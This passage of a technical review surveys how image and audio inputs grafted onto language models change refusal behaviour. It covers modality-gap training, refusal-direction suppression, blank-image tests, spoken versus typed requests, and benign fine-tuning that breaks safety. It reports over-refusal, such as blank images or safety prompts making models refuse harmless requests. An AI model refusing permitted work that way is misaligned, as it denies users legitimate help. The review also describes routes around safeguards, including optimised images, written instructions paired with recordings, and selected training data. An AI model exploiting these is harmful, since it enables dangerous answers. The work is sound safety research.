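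Computing the direction only from harmless requests, which the model answers with or without an image, would distinguish between the two explanations. Liu and colleagues added some ordinary image questions to their examples but didn't test harmless questions alone. They also didn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming. Some apparent refusals may just be confusion, since one sample reply from the corrected model reads "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean."

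### Narrowing the modality gap during training

If the distance between image and text states weakens refusals, models with a larger modality gap should refuse less. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the gap in several released models and in some they trained themselves. At each layer k they computed a distance Dₖ between the image tokens and the text tokens, based on the average and the spread of each group. They then combined the layers:

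gap = log Σₖ Dₖ

The gap correlated with the unsafe rate at 0.71. Measured earlier, after the caption stage that trains only the projector, it correlated with the finished model's unsafe rate at 0.78. The early and late gaps correlated at 0.93, so most of the differences between models were already there after the first stage.

These correlations are based on only the six models listed in the appendix, one of which was trained with the researchers' own method. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to reach the usual 5% significance level. Two pairs of models also share a caption stage, so the six aren't independent.

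The training experiment gives better evidence. ReGap, the method Yang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to the usual loss during the caption stage:

L = L_caption + α · (1/mn) · Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

The vectors v₁ to v_m are the image tokens, and t₁ to t_n are the embeddings of the caption's tokens. A warm-up sets α so that the two parts of the loss are about the same size. The penalty can reduce the gap only by changing where the projector places the image tokens.

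Yang and colleagues describe this as a fine-grained match between image and text, but the algebra shows something cruder. If t̄ is the average of the caption's embeddings, then for any image token v

(1/n) · Σ_b ‖v − t_b‖² = ‖v − t̄‖² + a term that doesn't depend on v

The penalty therefore pulls every image patch towards the same point, whether it shows a dog or the grass behind it, and only the caption loss keeps the patches distinct.

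Even so, image understanding suffered little. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell on eight of ten benchmarks, but most of the drops were small. The largest was on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, from 58.2 to 55.6. The average of the ten scores fell from 47.1 to 46.5. (The paper prints averages of 49.6 and 48.5, which don't match its individual scores.)

To test safety, Yang and colleagues used three versions of HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests with images. One version pairs the requests with ordinary photographs of a matching subject, and the other two use images made or altered to weaken refusals. They also used FigStep and three image sets from MM-SafetyBench. They used another language model to classify each reply as harmful or not.

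| Model | Average, before | Average, with ReGap | HADES photographs, before | HADES photographs, with ReGap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 50.4% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| ShareGPT4V | 39.5% | 30.6% | 47.2% | 36.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 (HADES only) | 54.4% | 30.1% | 55.7% | 38.3% |

ReGap reduced LLaVA's average unsafe rate modestly, by 5.6 points. Vicuna-7B, given the requests as text, had an average unsafe rate of 12.4%, which was 38 points lower than LLaVA's without ReGap, so ReGap removed 15% of the difference. On the HADES photographs it removed 39%. On FigStep, where the harmful request is written inside the picture, the rate fell only from 59.0% to 58.8%. Some of the remaining difference may come from the LoRA training in the conversation stage.

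MiniGPT-4 provides the cleanest test of the cause. Yang and colleagues trained it with its official code, and its recipe keeps the language model, Vicuna, frozen, so only the image tokens differ with and without ReGap. With ReGap, the average unsafe rate fell by 24.3 points.

Much of that drop comes from one of the three sets, where the rate fell from 59.5% to 14.8%. The researchers had optimised those images to provoke harmful answers, and such images may stop working after any change to the projector. On the other two sets the rate fell by 10.8 and 17.4 points. The tests of image understanding covered only LLaVA, so MiniGPT-4's new projector may also pass on less of the image. Some of the training data was missing, and neither version of the model could follow the instructions in MM-SafetyBench or FigStep.

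Other ways of narrowing the gap worked less well. Applying the penalty to LLaVA's first three layers lowered the unsafe rate on the HADES photographs to 63.2%, compared with 63.5% for the last layer. Applying it only in the conversation stage gave 67%, almost no improvement. If the size of the gap alone determined refusals, narrowing the gap deeper in the network should have helped more.

CMRM also did worse in Yang and colleagues' tests than in the original experiments. It reduced LLaVA's average unsafe rate only from 50.4% to 45.2%, and it raised the rate on FigStep by 3.8 points. The tests used a different base model, judge and requests from the VLSafe experiment, so they don't directly replicate it, but they suggest that the drop from 61.5% to 5.4% won't carry over to every set of requests. Together, the experiments support the modality gap as one cause of weaker refusals but leave most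 of LLaVA's problem unexplained.

### Poor alignment in particular layers

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, argue that the mismatch matters mainly in the layers that trigger a refusal. They gave models 20,531 pictures in seven categories, including blood, weapons and alcohol, and asked for descriptions of the objectionable content. They also ran the test with a caption in place of each picture. The table shows how often the models avoided an objectionable reply to the pictures of guns and to their captions, as judged by Llama 2 7B.

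| Model | Backbone, caption | Vision-language model, caption | Vision-language model, picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 52.5% | 51.9% | 2.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5% | 39.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4% | 86.9% | 5.7% |

The models responded to captions almost exactly as their backbones did, so in this test, image training did little to weaken text refusals. Because InstructBLIP keeps its Vicuna backbone frozen, changes to the backbone's weights can't explain InstructBLIP's fall from 39% to under 1%.

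Unlike in the blank-image tests, the pictures in this experiment contain the objectionable material, so a model may fail to refuse because it doesn't recognise what a picture shows. Refusal is also a questionable standard for some of the categories. Describing a photograph of a beer is harmless, so Qwen-VL-Chat's 83% refusal rate on alcohol captions looks more like over-refusal than correct behaviour that images undo.

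To find the layers responsible, Xu and colleagues converted the vector after each layer j into next-token probabilities Pⱼ and compared neighbouring layers:

Dⱼ(x) = log( Pⱼ(x) / Pⱼ₋₁(x) )

They judged that refusal begins at the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gained more than any other word. Attention to the harmful words in a text prompt also peaked in these layers. Blocking information from those words, five layers at a time, supported the view that refusal begins there. The model's internal states for a picture and its caption matched poorly at this depth, so these layers apparently couldn't detect harm in a picture as they did in its description.

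The method has two weaknesses. The prompt instructed the model to begin with an apology if the content was objectionable, so the layers it identified may be the ones that carry out this instruction. Reading words directly from intermediate layers can also mislead, as it did with the dog photographs in the GLM-5.2 graft.

When Liu and colleagues applied their correction only in layers 5 to 24 of LLaVA's 32, the unsafe rate was 16.9%, compared with 4.3% when they applied it in all layers. The middle layers account for most of the improvement, but the outer layers matter too, so the problem is not confined to one part of the network.

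Xu and colleagues propose a remedy called TGA, which retrieves text related to each training image and uses it to guide the image's hidden states towards those of text. They report that the model's refusals then extend to images without any image-based safety tuning.

### Refusal signals that come too late

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, focus on when signs of refusal appear as a prompt passes through the layers. They convert the vector at layer l into a score for every vocabulary entry, giving a long vector hₗ. A second vector r has a 1 for each refusal word, such as "sorry" or "cannot", and a 0 everywhere else. The strength of the refusal signal is the cosine similarity of the two:

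Fₗ = (hₗ · r) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖r‖)

For direct harmful requests, the refusal signal was strong throughout the network. For requests with a disguised purpose, it was weaker and peaked in later layers, latest of all when the request came with a generated image. The model also refused prompts with later peaks less often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model first has to turn the image into something like text, which leaves too few layers for the refusal to develop.

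This evidence is a correlation across a few kinds of prompt. In the same study, a direct harmful request with a matching generated image still produced a strong refusal signal, so an image doesn't always delay or suppress the signal. The disguised wording may cause much of the delay.

Jiang and colleagues used the signal to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, without training a classifier. For LLaVA, the AUC was 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on a set in which the harmful text is inside the image. If the harmful and harmless prompts were otherwise alike, LLaVA's internal states contain information about the harm in many requests that it still answers. The model may then be failing to act on that information, whereas Xu and colleagues think it doesn't recognise the harm properly.

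These accounts could all be partly right, since a displaced state might produce a signal that is both weak and late. But they all explain why an image reduces refusals, and on some models an image increases them.

### When a blank image increases refusals

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report blank-image tests they ran on eleven models in August 2026. Four were hosted models accessed through their developers' services, and seven were open models. Within each test, the text stayed the same and every prompt included the same blank image file. The tests used borderline requests from the OR-Bench benchmark, which are harmless but sound harmful, on subjects such as privacy, self-harm and violence. Another 100 requests from the benchmark are actually harmful. GPT-5 mini judged the replies.

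The first four rows are the hosted models. Each pair of figures gives the rate without an image and then with the blank one.

| Model | Borderline harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
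| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53% → 82% | 2% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72% → 80% | 2% → 2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4% → 13% | not given |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% → 2% | 37% → 76% |

On three of the four hosted models, the blank image raised refusals of borderline harmless requests by 23 to 51 percentage points. Refusals of neutral instructions rose by at most two points on three hosted models, but from 1% to 14% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The borderline requests came from only two subject categories, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 300 requests from ten categories. The increases were slightly larger, at 35 to 52 points.

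Among the open models, Qwen3-VL-8B showed a clear increase, and two further runs gave similar results. The changes for Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 could be due to chance. Gemma 3's nine-point rise is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B changed in the opposite direction. Pixtral refused almost no borderline requests with or without the blank image, but the image raised its harmful answers by 33 points. For LLaVA, 39 of the 100 harmful requests got a harmful answer only with the image, and none did only without it. These results support the earlier VLSafe finding, this time using different requests and a judge that checks for harm. In one example that Zhang and colleagues quote, the model answered both times but left out its opening warning when the image was there. Some of the increase may therefore come from lost warnings more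 than from lost refusals.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, adding a large blank image to the prompt raised refusals from 54% to 86%. The image added about 2,300 tokens, but length doesn't explain the increase, because the same number of tokens of irrelevant text left refusals at 54%. Mentioning an image in the system prompt doesn't explain it either. When the system prompt mentioned an image in both conditions, attaching the blank image still raised refusals from 59% to 79%.

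**Filters around the model.** The increase in refusals doesn't require a moderation system added by a hosting company, because it also appeared when Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on their own machines without one. They also ran Gemma 3 both on a commercial host and on their own server, and the refusal rates differed by at most three points. But adding an image changes Gemma's refusal rate only slightly, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether filters affect the other hosted models.

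**The kind of image.** On some models, refusals depend on which meaningless image is attached. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black image than with a white one of the same size, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused 16 points more often with a larger white image than with a small one. GPT-4o mini's refusals varied by no more than eight points across ten different images. Extra caution could be reasonable if users attach pictures more often to risky requests, but that reason would apply equally to any meaningless picture. The differences therefore rule out a precise rule that any attached image calls for the same extra caution, though safety training might still have taught some models a rough version of it.

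**Telling the model to ignore the image.** A system prompt that called the image a meaningless placeholder removed only 6 to 12 percentage points of the increase in refusals on the three affected hosted models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the blank image alone had not changed the refusal rate, the prompt raised it from 15% to 47%. A similar instruction raised it to 39% even when Zhang and colleagues attached no image.

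The caution also prevented some harm. With the blank image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no harmful answers, down from 18%, but it refused 51 more of the 100 borderline requests. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many times worse a harmful answer must be than a mistaken refusal for this trade to break even:

k = ((1 − π) / π) · (Δ_harmless / Δ_harmful)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, and the two Δs are the extra mistaken refusals and the prevented harmful answers, both in percentage points. For Claude the second factor is 51/18, or 2.8, so if 1% of requests are harmful, k is about 280. This assumes every harmless request is borderline. Claude's refusals of neutral instructions didn't rise, so the break-even point for ordinary traffic is much lower.

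### Does later safety training explain the reversal?

A plausible explanation is that some developers have since included images in safety training, which taught their models to be more careful whenever an image is present. LLaVA-1.5 had no such training and learned to refuse from text, so an image weakens its refusals.

Safety tuning can remove LLaVA's weakness. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images. With a blank image, the unsafe rate on VLSafe was 0.0% for one and 0.1% for the other, down from 56.9% before the tuning. But they didn't test how often these versions refuse borderline harmless requests with and without an image, so it isn't known whether the tuning also made them overcautious, like the hosted models.

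The Qwen results give some indirect support. In a single run with the same judge, the blank image raised refusals of borderline requests by 8 points on Qwen2-VL, 1 point on Qwen2.5-VL and 28 points on Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three. But each release also changed the encoder and the training data, and Zhang and colleagues say their results can't identify safety training as the cause. Qwen2-VL already refused 72% of the requests without an image, which left less room for an increase.

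Other comparisons fit the explanation less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite come from the same developer and generation, yet only Flash-Lite became more cautious with the blank image. Zhang and colleagues also sorted five open models by how much safety training they appeared to have. Four fell into the same group, but their changes ranged from 0 to 32 points. The amount of safety training, at least when measured this roughly, doesn't predict the result. The specific training examples may matter more, but developers seldom publish them.

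The two models that gave more harmful answers with the blank image already had weak refusals, with 48% and 37% harmful answers without an image. But models that refuse well on text can also fail when an image is added. On VLSafe, LLaVA refused 98% of requests without an image but failed on more than half with a blank one. Qwen2-VL also gave few harmful answers on text, but the blank image did not affect its responses to harmful requests. The difference may be due to safety training with images, much longer training on images in general, or both.

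A direct test would compare three versions of one graft: the original, a copy safety-tuned on examples with images, and a copy safety-tuned on the same examples as text alone. Each version would receive harmful and borderline harmless requests, with and without a blank image. The results would show whether the image examples cause the extra caution.

Until someone does this, LLaVA-1.5 is the best guide among the eleven models to how a new low-budget graft will behave, because it is a text model with a small connector and no safety training on images. But its backbone dates from 2023, and a stronger one may respond differently. A developer can check a particular graft by adding one blank image to an existing set of refusal tests, if the set includes borderline harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

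## Testing refusals of spoken requests

A spoken request, unlike a picture, has an exact written equivalent, so a developer can type a harmful request to the adapted model, play it a recording of the same words, and compare the replies. The developer also gives the typed requests to the original backbone. As with images, the total change in the harmful-answer rate can then be split into the effect of training, measured by comparing the two models on typed requests, and the effect of the new input.

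The spoken and typed versions of a request have to match in everything else. If a recording comes with a written instruction such as "answer the question in the audio", the typed version needs the same instruction. It also helps to transcribe the recordings with an ordinary speech recogniser and give the transcripts to the original language model. If it refuses them as often as it refuses the typed requests, poor sound can't explain the adapted model's failures to refuse.

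### The same requests, typed and spoken

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) converted the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench to speech with Google's text-to-speech service. The recordings average about five seconds. A program searched the replies for refusal phrases. The last column of the table gives GPT-4o mini's ratings, from 1 to 5, of the answers to harmless spoken questions.

| System | Refused when typed | Refused when spoken | Answers to harmless speech |
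| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper transcript, then Llama 3.1 8B | 96.5% | 98.1% | 4.53 |
| DiVA | 99.2% | 98.3% | 3.67 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7% | 96.7% | 3.74 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.5% | 11.3% | 3.70 |
| VITA | 95.2% | 26.7% | 3.38 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 92.9% | 57.5% | 2.32 |
| Mini-Omni | 86.3% | 37.1% | 1.95 |

LLaMA-Omni, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B, refused 512 of the typed requests but only 59 of the spoken ones. The pipeline in the first row, which uses the same language model and version of Whisper, refused 510 of the spoken requests. The recordings were therefore intelligible, and the original Llama would have refused nearly all of them.

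Poor comprehension doesn't explain LLaMA-Omni's result either. DiVA refused 98% of the harmful recordings, even though it answered harmless spoken questions only about as well as LLaMA-Omni and both models did little better than guessing on spoken multiple-choice questions.

LLaMA-Omni's developers had trained its language model further. Chen and colleagues found that this lowered its overall score on typed tasks from 81.4 to 74.3, and that instruction following declined the most. Its refusals of typed requests didn't fall, so a developer who tested only typed requests would have concluded that the model was safe.

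The low refusal rates of the two Mini-Omni models are harder to interpret. Their language model has only half a billion parameters, and many of their replies may be neither refusals nor useful answers. The phrase search can't separate harmful replies from confused ones, for these models or for LLaMA-Omni.

### Audio models and their backbones

VoiceBench includes LLaMA-Omni's backbone but not those of most other models. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), a different group from ReGap's developers, compared four open models with their backbones. They presented 350 harmful questions from FigStep as plain text and synthetic speech instead of pictures, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies.

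Each model answered every question five times. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of the five replies was harmful. Every version included the same written request for detailed steps.

| Audio model | Backbone, typed | Audio model, typed | Audio model, spoken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Audio | 21.8% | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.8% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 80.9% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
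| SALMONN-13B | 76.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not available | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Qwen2-Audio's total rise over the backbone is 34.9 points, of which training accounts for 6.7 and speech for 28.2. For the older Qwen-Audio, training accounts for 22.2 points and speech for 33.2. These figures overstate how often a user would get a harmful answer, because a question counts if any one of its five replies is harmful. Of Qwen2-Audio's individual replies, 10.9% were harmful for typed questions and 28.1% for spoken ones.

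The written request for detailed steps raised the Qwen backbone's rate on typed questions from 8.1% to 21.8%. Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen2-Audio on the recordings alone, and its rate was 25.4%, compared with 21.0% on the plain typed questions. Speaking the question therefore added only about four points without the written instruction, compared with 28 with it.

Qwen2-Audio seems to refuse harmful questions that are spoken aloud, but much less reliably when a written instruction tells it what to do with the recording. This probably explains why it did so well on VoiceBench, where the models received only the recording. If users can combine speech and text, a graft needs testing both with recordings alone and with recordings accompanied by written instructions.

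The backbone comparison has a weakness. Yang and colleagues treated Qwen-7B-Chat as the backbone of both Qwen audio models, but VoiceBench lists Qwen2-Audio's backbone as Qwen-7B. If that means the version without chat training, the first column isn't a true "before" figure for Qwen2-Audio. This doesn't change the effect of speech, which was measured by testing the same model in two ways.

SALMONN's results provide little evidence about lost refusals because its Vicuna backbones had no dedicated safety training and already gave harmful answers to most of the questions. Yang and colleagues say the SALMONN models scored lower than their backbones because many of their replies were irrelevant.

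### Where the tendency to refuse comes from

A graft could refuse a spoken request because its connector marks the request as harmful, or because the language model treats the content as it would treat text. In September 2026, Foo and Lee tested both explanations on five audio models in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*.

They used 588 harmful requests in synthetic speech, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. To measure how strongly a model leaned towards refusing, they compared the probabilities of the words that typically begin a refusal with those that typically begin an answer:

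G = log( P_refusal / P_answer )

When G is zero, both kinds of opening are equally likely. G averaged 6.85 for harmful requests on Qwen2.5-Omni, which makes a refusal opening about 940 times as likely as the other kind.

Foo and Lee then suppressed the part of the internal signal that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, at one point in the network at a time. If G fell, the tendency to refuse depended on the signal at that point. They derived the signal from some categories of harm and measured the effect on others, except with Audio Flamingo 3.

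| Model | Harmful speech refused, unmodified | Change in G, connector | Change in G, language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | −0.01 | −7.10 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | −0.07 | −6.03 |
| Ultravox 0.4.1 | 83% | +0.40 | −7.69 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | not given | −4.22 |
| Voxtral | 60% | −0.004 | −5.56 |

The large changes all came from the middle and late layers of the language model. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the signal derived from typed requests had 99% of the effect of the one derived from speech. The model apparently refuses typed and spoken requests through much the same mechanism, which comes from the text model.

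The connector still has to carry the audio to the language model, since G fell by 4.7 when Foo and Lee blanked out all of the encoder's output. They tested only particular directions in the connector's output, so they could have missed a more scattered representation of harm there.

Their results also show that information found in a network may have little effect on its behavior. Harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable in an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, but suppressing the difference there lowered G by only 0.1, so the model's refusals hardly depended on that one layer. A similar caution applies to the refusal signals that other researchers have read out of image models.

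The harmless requests came from fixed templates, while the harmful ones were worded more naturally, so the signal partly reflects wording rather than harm. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect in Qwen2.5-Omni's language model shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, still far larger than the 0.03 in the early layer. The test therefore seems reliable for locating the effect but not for measuring its size.

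G also measures only the first word or so of a reply. Suppressing the signal changed G by similar amounts in several models, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA's. A developer who measures only the opening words may therefore misjudge the full reply.

Anyone building a graft has reason to choose a backbone that refuses well. Foo and Lee found no sign that the connectors they tested supply a separate safeguard, so a graft will probably refuse poorly if its backbone does.

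### Does a frozen backbone keep spoken refusals?

Foo and Lee planned to include LLaMA-Omni but left it out because it refused almost nothing. Like Ultravox 0.4.1 and DeSTA2.5, it is built on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The obvious difference is that LLaMA-Omni's language model was trained further. Foo and Lee describe DeSTA's language model as frozen, and Fixie AI describes Ultravox's the same way in its repository. DiVA's developers also described its Llama model as frozen, although the weights they released don't quite match the original.

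The three Llama-based models described as frozen refused between 83% and 98% of harmful spoken requests, while the one with a retrained language model refused 11% or fewer. This difference fits the idea that freezing protects refusals, but it could have several other causes.

Ultravox and DiVA were trained to reply to speech as the text model replies to the transcript, which directly rewarded the right kind of behaviour. DeSTA gives its language model an automatic transcript alongside the audio tokens, so it can refuse based on ordinary text. The training data also differed, and DiVA's figure comes from a different set of requests. Any of these differences could matter more than freezing the language model.

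Freezing the language model can't be strictly necessary for refusing harmful spoken requests. Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful recording, and its lower accuracy on written questions suggests that its language model changed during training. Freezing may not be sufficient either, but this is unclear because Foo and Lee don't report how many of the same requests the original Llama refuses when they are typed. If it refuses 99%, speech lowered Ultravox's refusal rate by 16 points, but if it refuses 85%, speech barely lowered it.

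A controlled test would train the same connector on the same recordings twice, once with a frozen backbone and once with LoRA, then run the typed and spoken requests on both. It would also need to repeat both runs with transcription as the training target, to separate the effect of freezing from that of distillation. Until someone runs this test, freezing is the better choice, because it at least guarantees that typed refusals don't change.

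### What harmless audio training does to refusals

Once a language model can take audio input, its developer may want to train it further on recordings from a particular field. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, tested how such training affects three finished audio models: Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. They froze the encoders and trained the language models with LoRA.

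The main training set contained 6,083 factual questions, recorded by people from 11 English-speaking regions. Roh and colleagues trained on random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% of the questions. They also trained on samples that one of several encoders placed close to harmful requests. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to the AdvBench instructions in synthetic speech, as judged by a trained classifier.

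| Model | Before | Random 25% | Random 50% | Random 75% | Highest with selected data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% | 87.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 37.7% |

The random samples are the better guide for a developer who has no reason to pick such data. They raised the rate in eight of nine cases, by up to 28 points. The selected questions would look just as harmless to a person. One asked when the polio vaccine was developed, and an encoder had placed it next to a request about hacking.

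The 87% result is an extreme case, from Kimi-Audio trained on a selected quarter of the questions. With half the questions, selected the same way, the rate was 27.5%. On a second set of 939 harmful prompts, the model trained on a quarter of the questions gave harmful answers to 26.3%, up from 14.2% before training. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the selected recordings, the rate on AdvBench was only 1.0%. Small changes in the training data can evidently change the results a lot.

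Roh and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each one converts sound for its language model. But they trained Kimi-Audio for five passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0002, and Audio Flamingo 3 for three passes at a tenth of that rate. The extra passes and higher learning rate might explain part of Kimi-Audio's larger losses.

The study compares training the same model on the same content as speech and as text, and image researchers still lack an equivalent comparison. Audio Flamingo 3's rate rose from 7.7% to 20.2% after training on a selected quarter of the questions as speech, but fell to 2.1% after training on their transcripts. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was higher after training on text (16.4%) than on speech (9.4%). So training on speech can do more harm than training on the same content as text, but it doesn't always. The tests used only spoken harmful requests,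 so the effect on refusals of typed requests is unknown.

Ordinary tests gave little warning. On a set of spoken reasoning questions, three of the damaged models changed by −5.3, −4.0 and +0.7 points.

### Recognising harm without refusing

According to Roh and colleagues, the trained models still recognised harmful requests, but this recognition no longer led them to refuse. The researchers measured an internal signal that separates refused from answered requests. In the original Audio Flamingo 3, the signal rose sharply in the late layers, reaching about 186 near the end of the network. After training on a selected three-quarters of the spoken questions, it reached only about 8. Training on the transcripts preserved much more of the signal.

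The evidence for lost refusal in that model is good, but the evidence for intact recognition is more indirect. The encoder was frozen, so the language model received the same information as before, but that doesn't show that it still recognized the information as harmful. Roh and colleagues examined only Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni in this way, not Kimi-Audio, which had the worst results. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they also had only one answered request to compare with 519 refused ones.

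A stronger argument comes from the first of their two defences. Without further training the model, they added a short system prompt telling it to decline harmful, illegal or unethical requests.

| Trained model | AdvBench, no prompt | AdvBench, with prompt | Second set, no prompt | Second set, with prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-Audio | 65.6% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 0.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.4% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.9% |
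| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.1% | 0.6% | 24.9% | 5.9% |

A model that could no longer tell which requests were harmful couldn't follow such an instruction selectively. But the table doesn't show that the models were selective, because Roh and colleagues report no refusal rates for harmless requests with the prompt. The models may have started refusing those too. Roh and colleagues say these versions had the highest harmful-answer rates, but their results include a version of each model with a higher rate, such as the 87% version of Kimi-Audio.

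The second defence is to train only on questions that lie far from harmful requests. When Roh and colleagues chose them by what the speaker said, Audio Flamingo 3's rate fell to between 2.3% and 3.3%, and Kimi-Audio's to between 0.2% and 3.3%, both better than before training. When they chose by how the recordings sounded, Kimi-Audio's rate reached 21.5% in one case. Qwen2.5-Omni got worse on AdvBench with every selection, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. (Some of its figures are identical across different tests, which may be a copying error.)

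Choosing the training data carefully takes little effort and may help, but it isn't reliable enough to replace testing. The system prompt is easy to try on any model with an added adapter, provided the developer also checks that the model still answers harmless requests.

### Harmless speech that sounds harmful

Audio adds a kind of over-refusal that typed tests can't detect, because background sound can change what a sentence means. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines alarming speech with background sounds that make it harmless, such as those of an emergency response, a game or a stage show. The core set has 500 recordings, and variations in the speaker's sex, emotion and speed bring the total to 3,000.

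Three people checked 50 of the recordings. They judged the speech harmful on its own in 92% of cases and harmless with its background in 95%.

All 12 models refused some of the harmless recordings, at rates from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background, the average refusal rate fell for every model. The models had evidently given too little weight to the background sounds or failed to interpret them.

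The benchmark also measures how often models refuse the same speech without the background. Its combined score M is the harmonic mean of the true-refusal rate T and the share of harmless recordings that the model didn't refuse, where O is the over-refusal rate:

M = 2 · T · (1 − O) / (T + 1 − O)

The published averages imply a true-refusal rate of roughly 83% for both Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Qwen2-Audio separated harmful from harmless recordings well, while Gemini refused most of both. GPT-Audio-mini had a low over-refusal rate, 20.2%, but mostly because it refused few requests of either kind. The averages imply that it refused only about 26% of the harmful speech.

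Qwen2-Audio's good result has another possible explanation. The harmful recordings have no background sound, so a model might refuse fewer of the mixed recordings only because the background makes the words harder to recognize. Adding an unrelated background that leaves the request harmful would test this.

A system prompt that stressed safety raised over-refusal, in some cases to 100%, which is a reason for caution about the near-zero rates that Roh and colleagues obtained with a similar prompt. Asking the model to reason about the background first lowered over-refusal of harmless recordings by 23 to 26 points on three models. The published comparison for that method doesn't include harmful speech, so its effect on safety is unknown.

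### From synthetic to human voices

All of the harmful requests in these five studies were in synthetic speech, usually a faithful reading of a written prompt. People hesitate, correct themselves and talk over noise, but these recordings are clean and fluent, so a model may only have to turn them into something like text and refuse as usual.

The only direct comparison of real and synthetic speech used harmless questions. Chen and colleagues collected 200 recordings people had made on their own devices and produced a synthetic version of each. All six systems they compared answered the synthetic versions better. LLaMA-Omni's rating fell from 3.67 out of 5 on synthetic speech to 3.46 on real speech, and VITA's fell from 3.21 to 2.15. Accents also lowered scores more in real recordings than in synthetic ones.

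We can't tell from these losses whether refusals would rise or fall. A model that misses the harmful part of a real recording might answer a different, harmless question, or it might understand enough of the request to help without recognizing that it should refuse. Foo and Lee repeated their main comparison on Qwen2.5-Omni with three more synthetic voices and got the same pattern, but they didn't test human recordings.

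Refusal rates can also vary with how a request is spoken. In AOR-Bench, Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of the harmless recordings with male voices and 41.8% of those with female voices, although the words and backgrounds were the same. Emotion and speed also changed the rates, in different directions for different models. In *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, a survey of tests for audio models, Yang, Ho and Lee (2025) write that evaluations often overlook people with speech disorders and that safety tests seldom also measure helpfulness.

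With little effort, a developer can partly check whether a refusal rate measured with synthetic speech holds for the adapted model's actual users. Several people record a few dozen of the harmful test requests and as many harmless ones that sound alarming. The developer then compares the model's responses to these recordings with its responses to synthetic versions of the same sentences.

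## Restoring refusals and what each repair costs

A developer can repair weakened refusals during image training, after it, or each time someone uses the model. Any of these repairs can make the model refuse harmless requests or get worse at answering questions about pictures.

Most of the training repairs use the VLGuard dataset, which Zong and colleagues published in 2024. Its training data contains 977 conversations about unsafe pictures and 1,023 about harmless ones, according to Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*. In a typical conversation about a harmless picture, the user asks an ordinary question, such as which brand of beer the photograph shows, and the model answers. The user then asks a harmful question, and the model refuses and explains why.

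Lee and colleagues tried several repairs on their Llama 2 Chat graft. Merging, in the last row, averages the weights of two trained versions.

| Version | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Refusals of harmless questions | Accuracy on image tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama 2 Chat | 10.4% | not applicable | 68.0% | not applicable |
| Graft without repair | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
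| VLGuard mixed into image training | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
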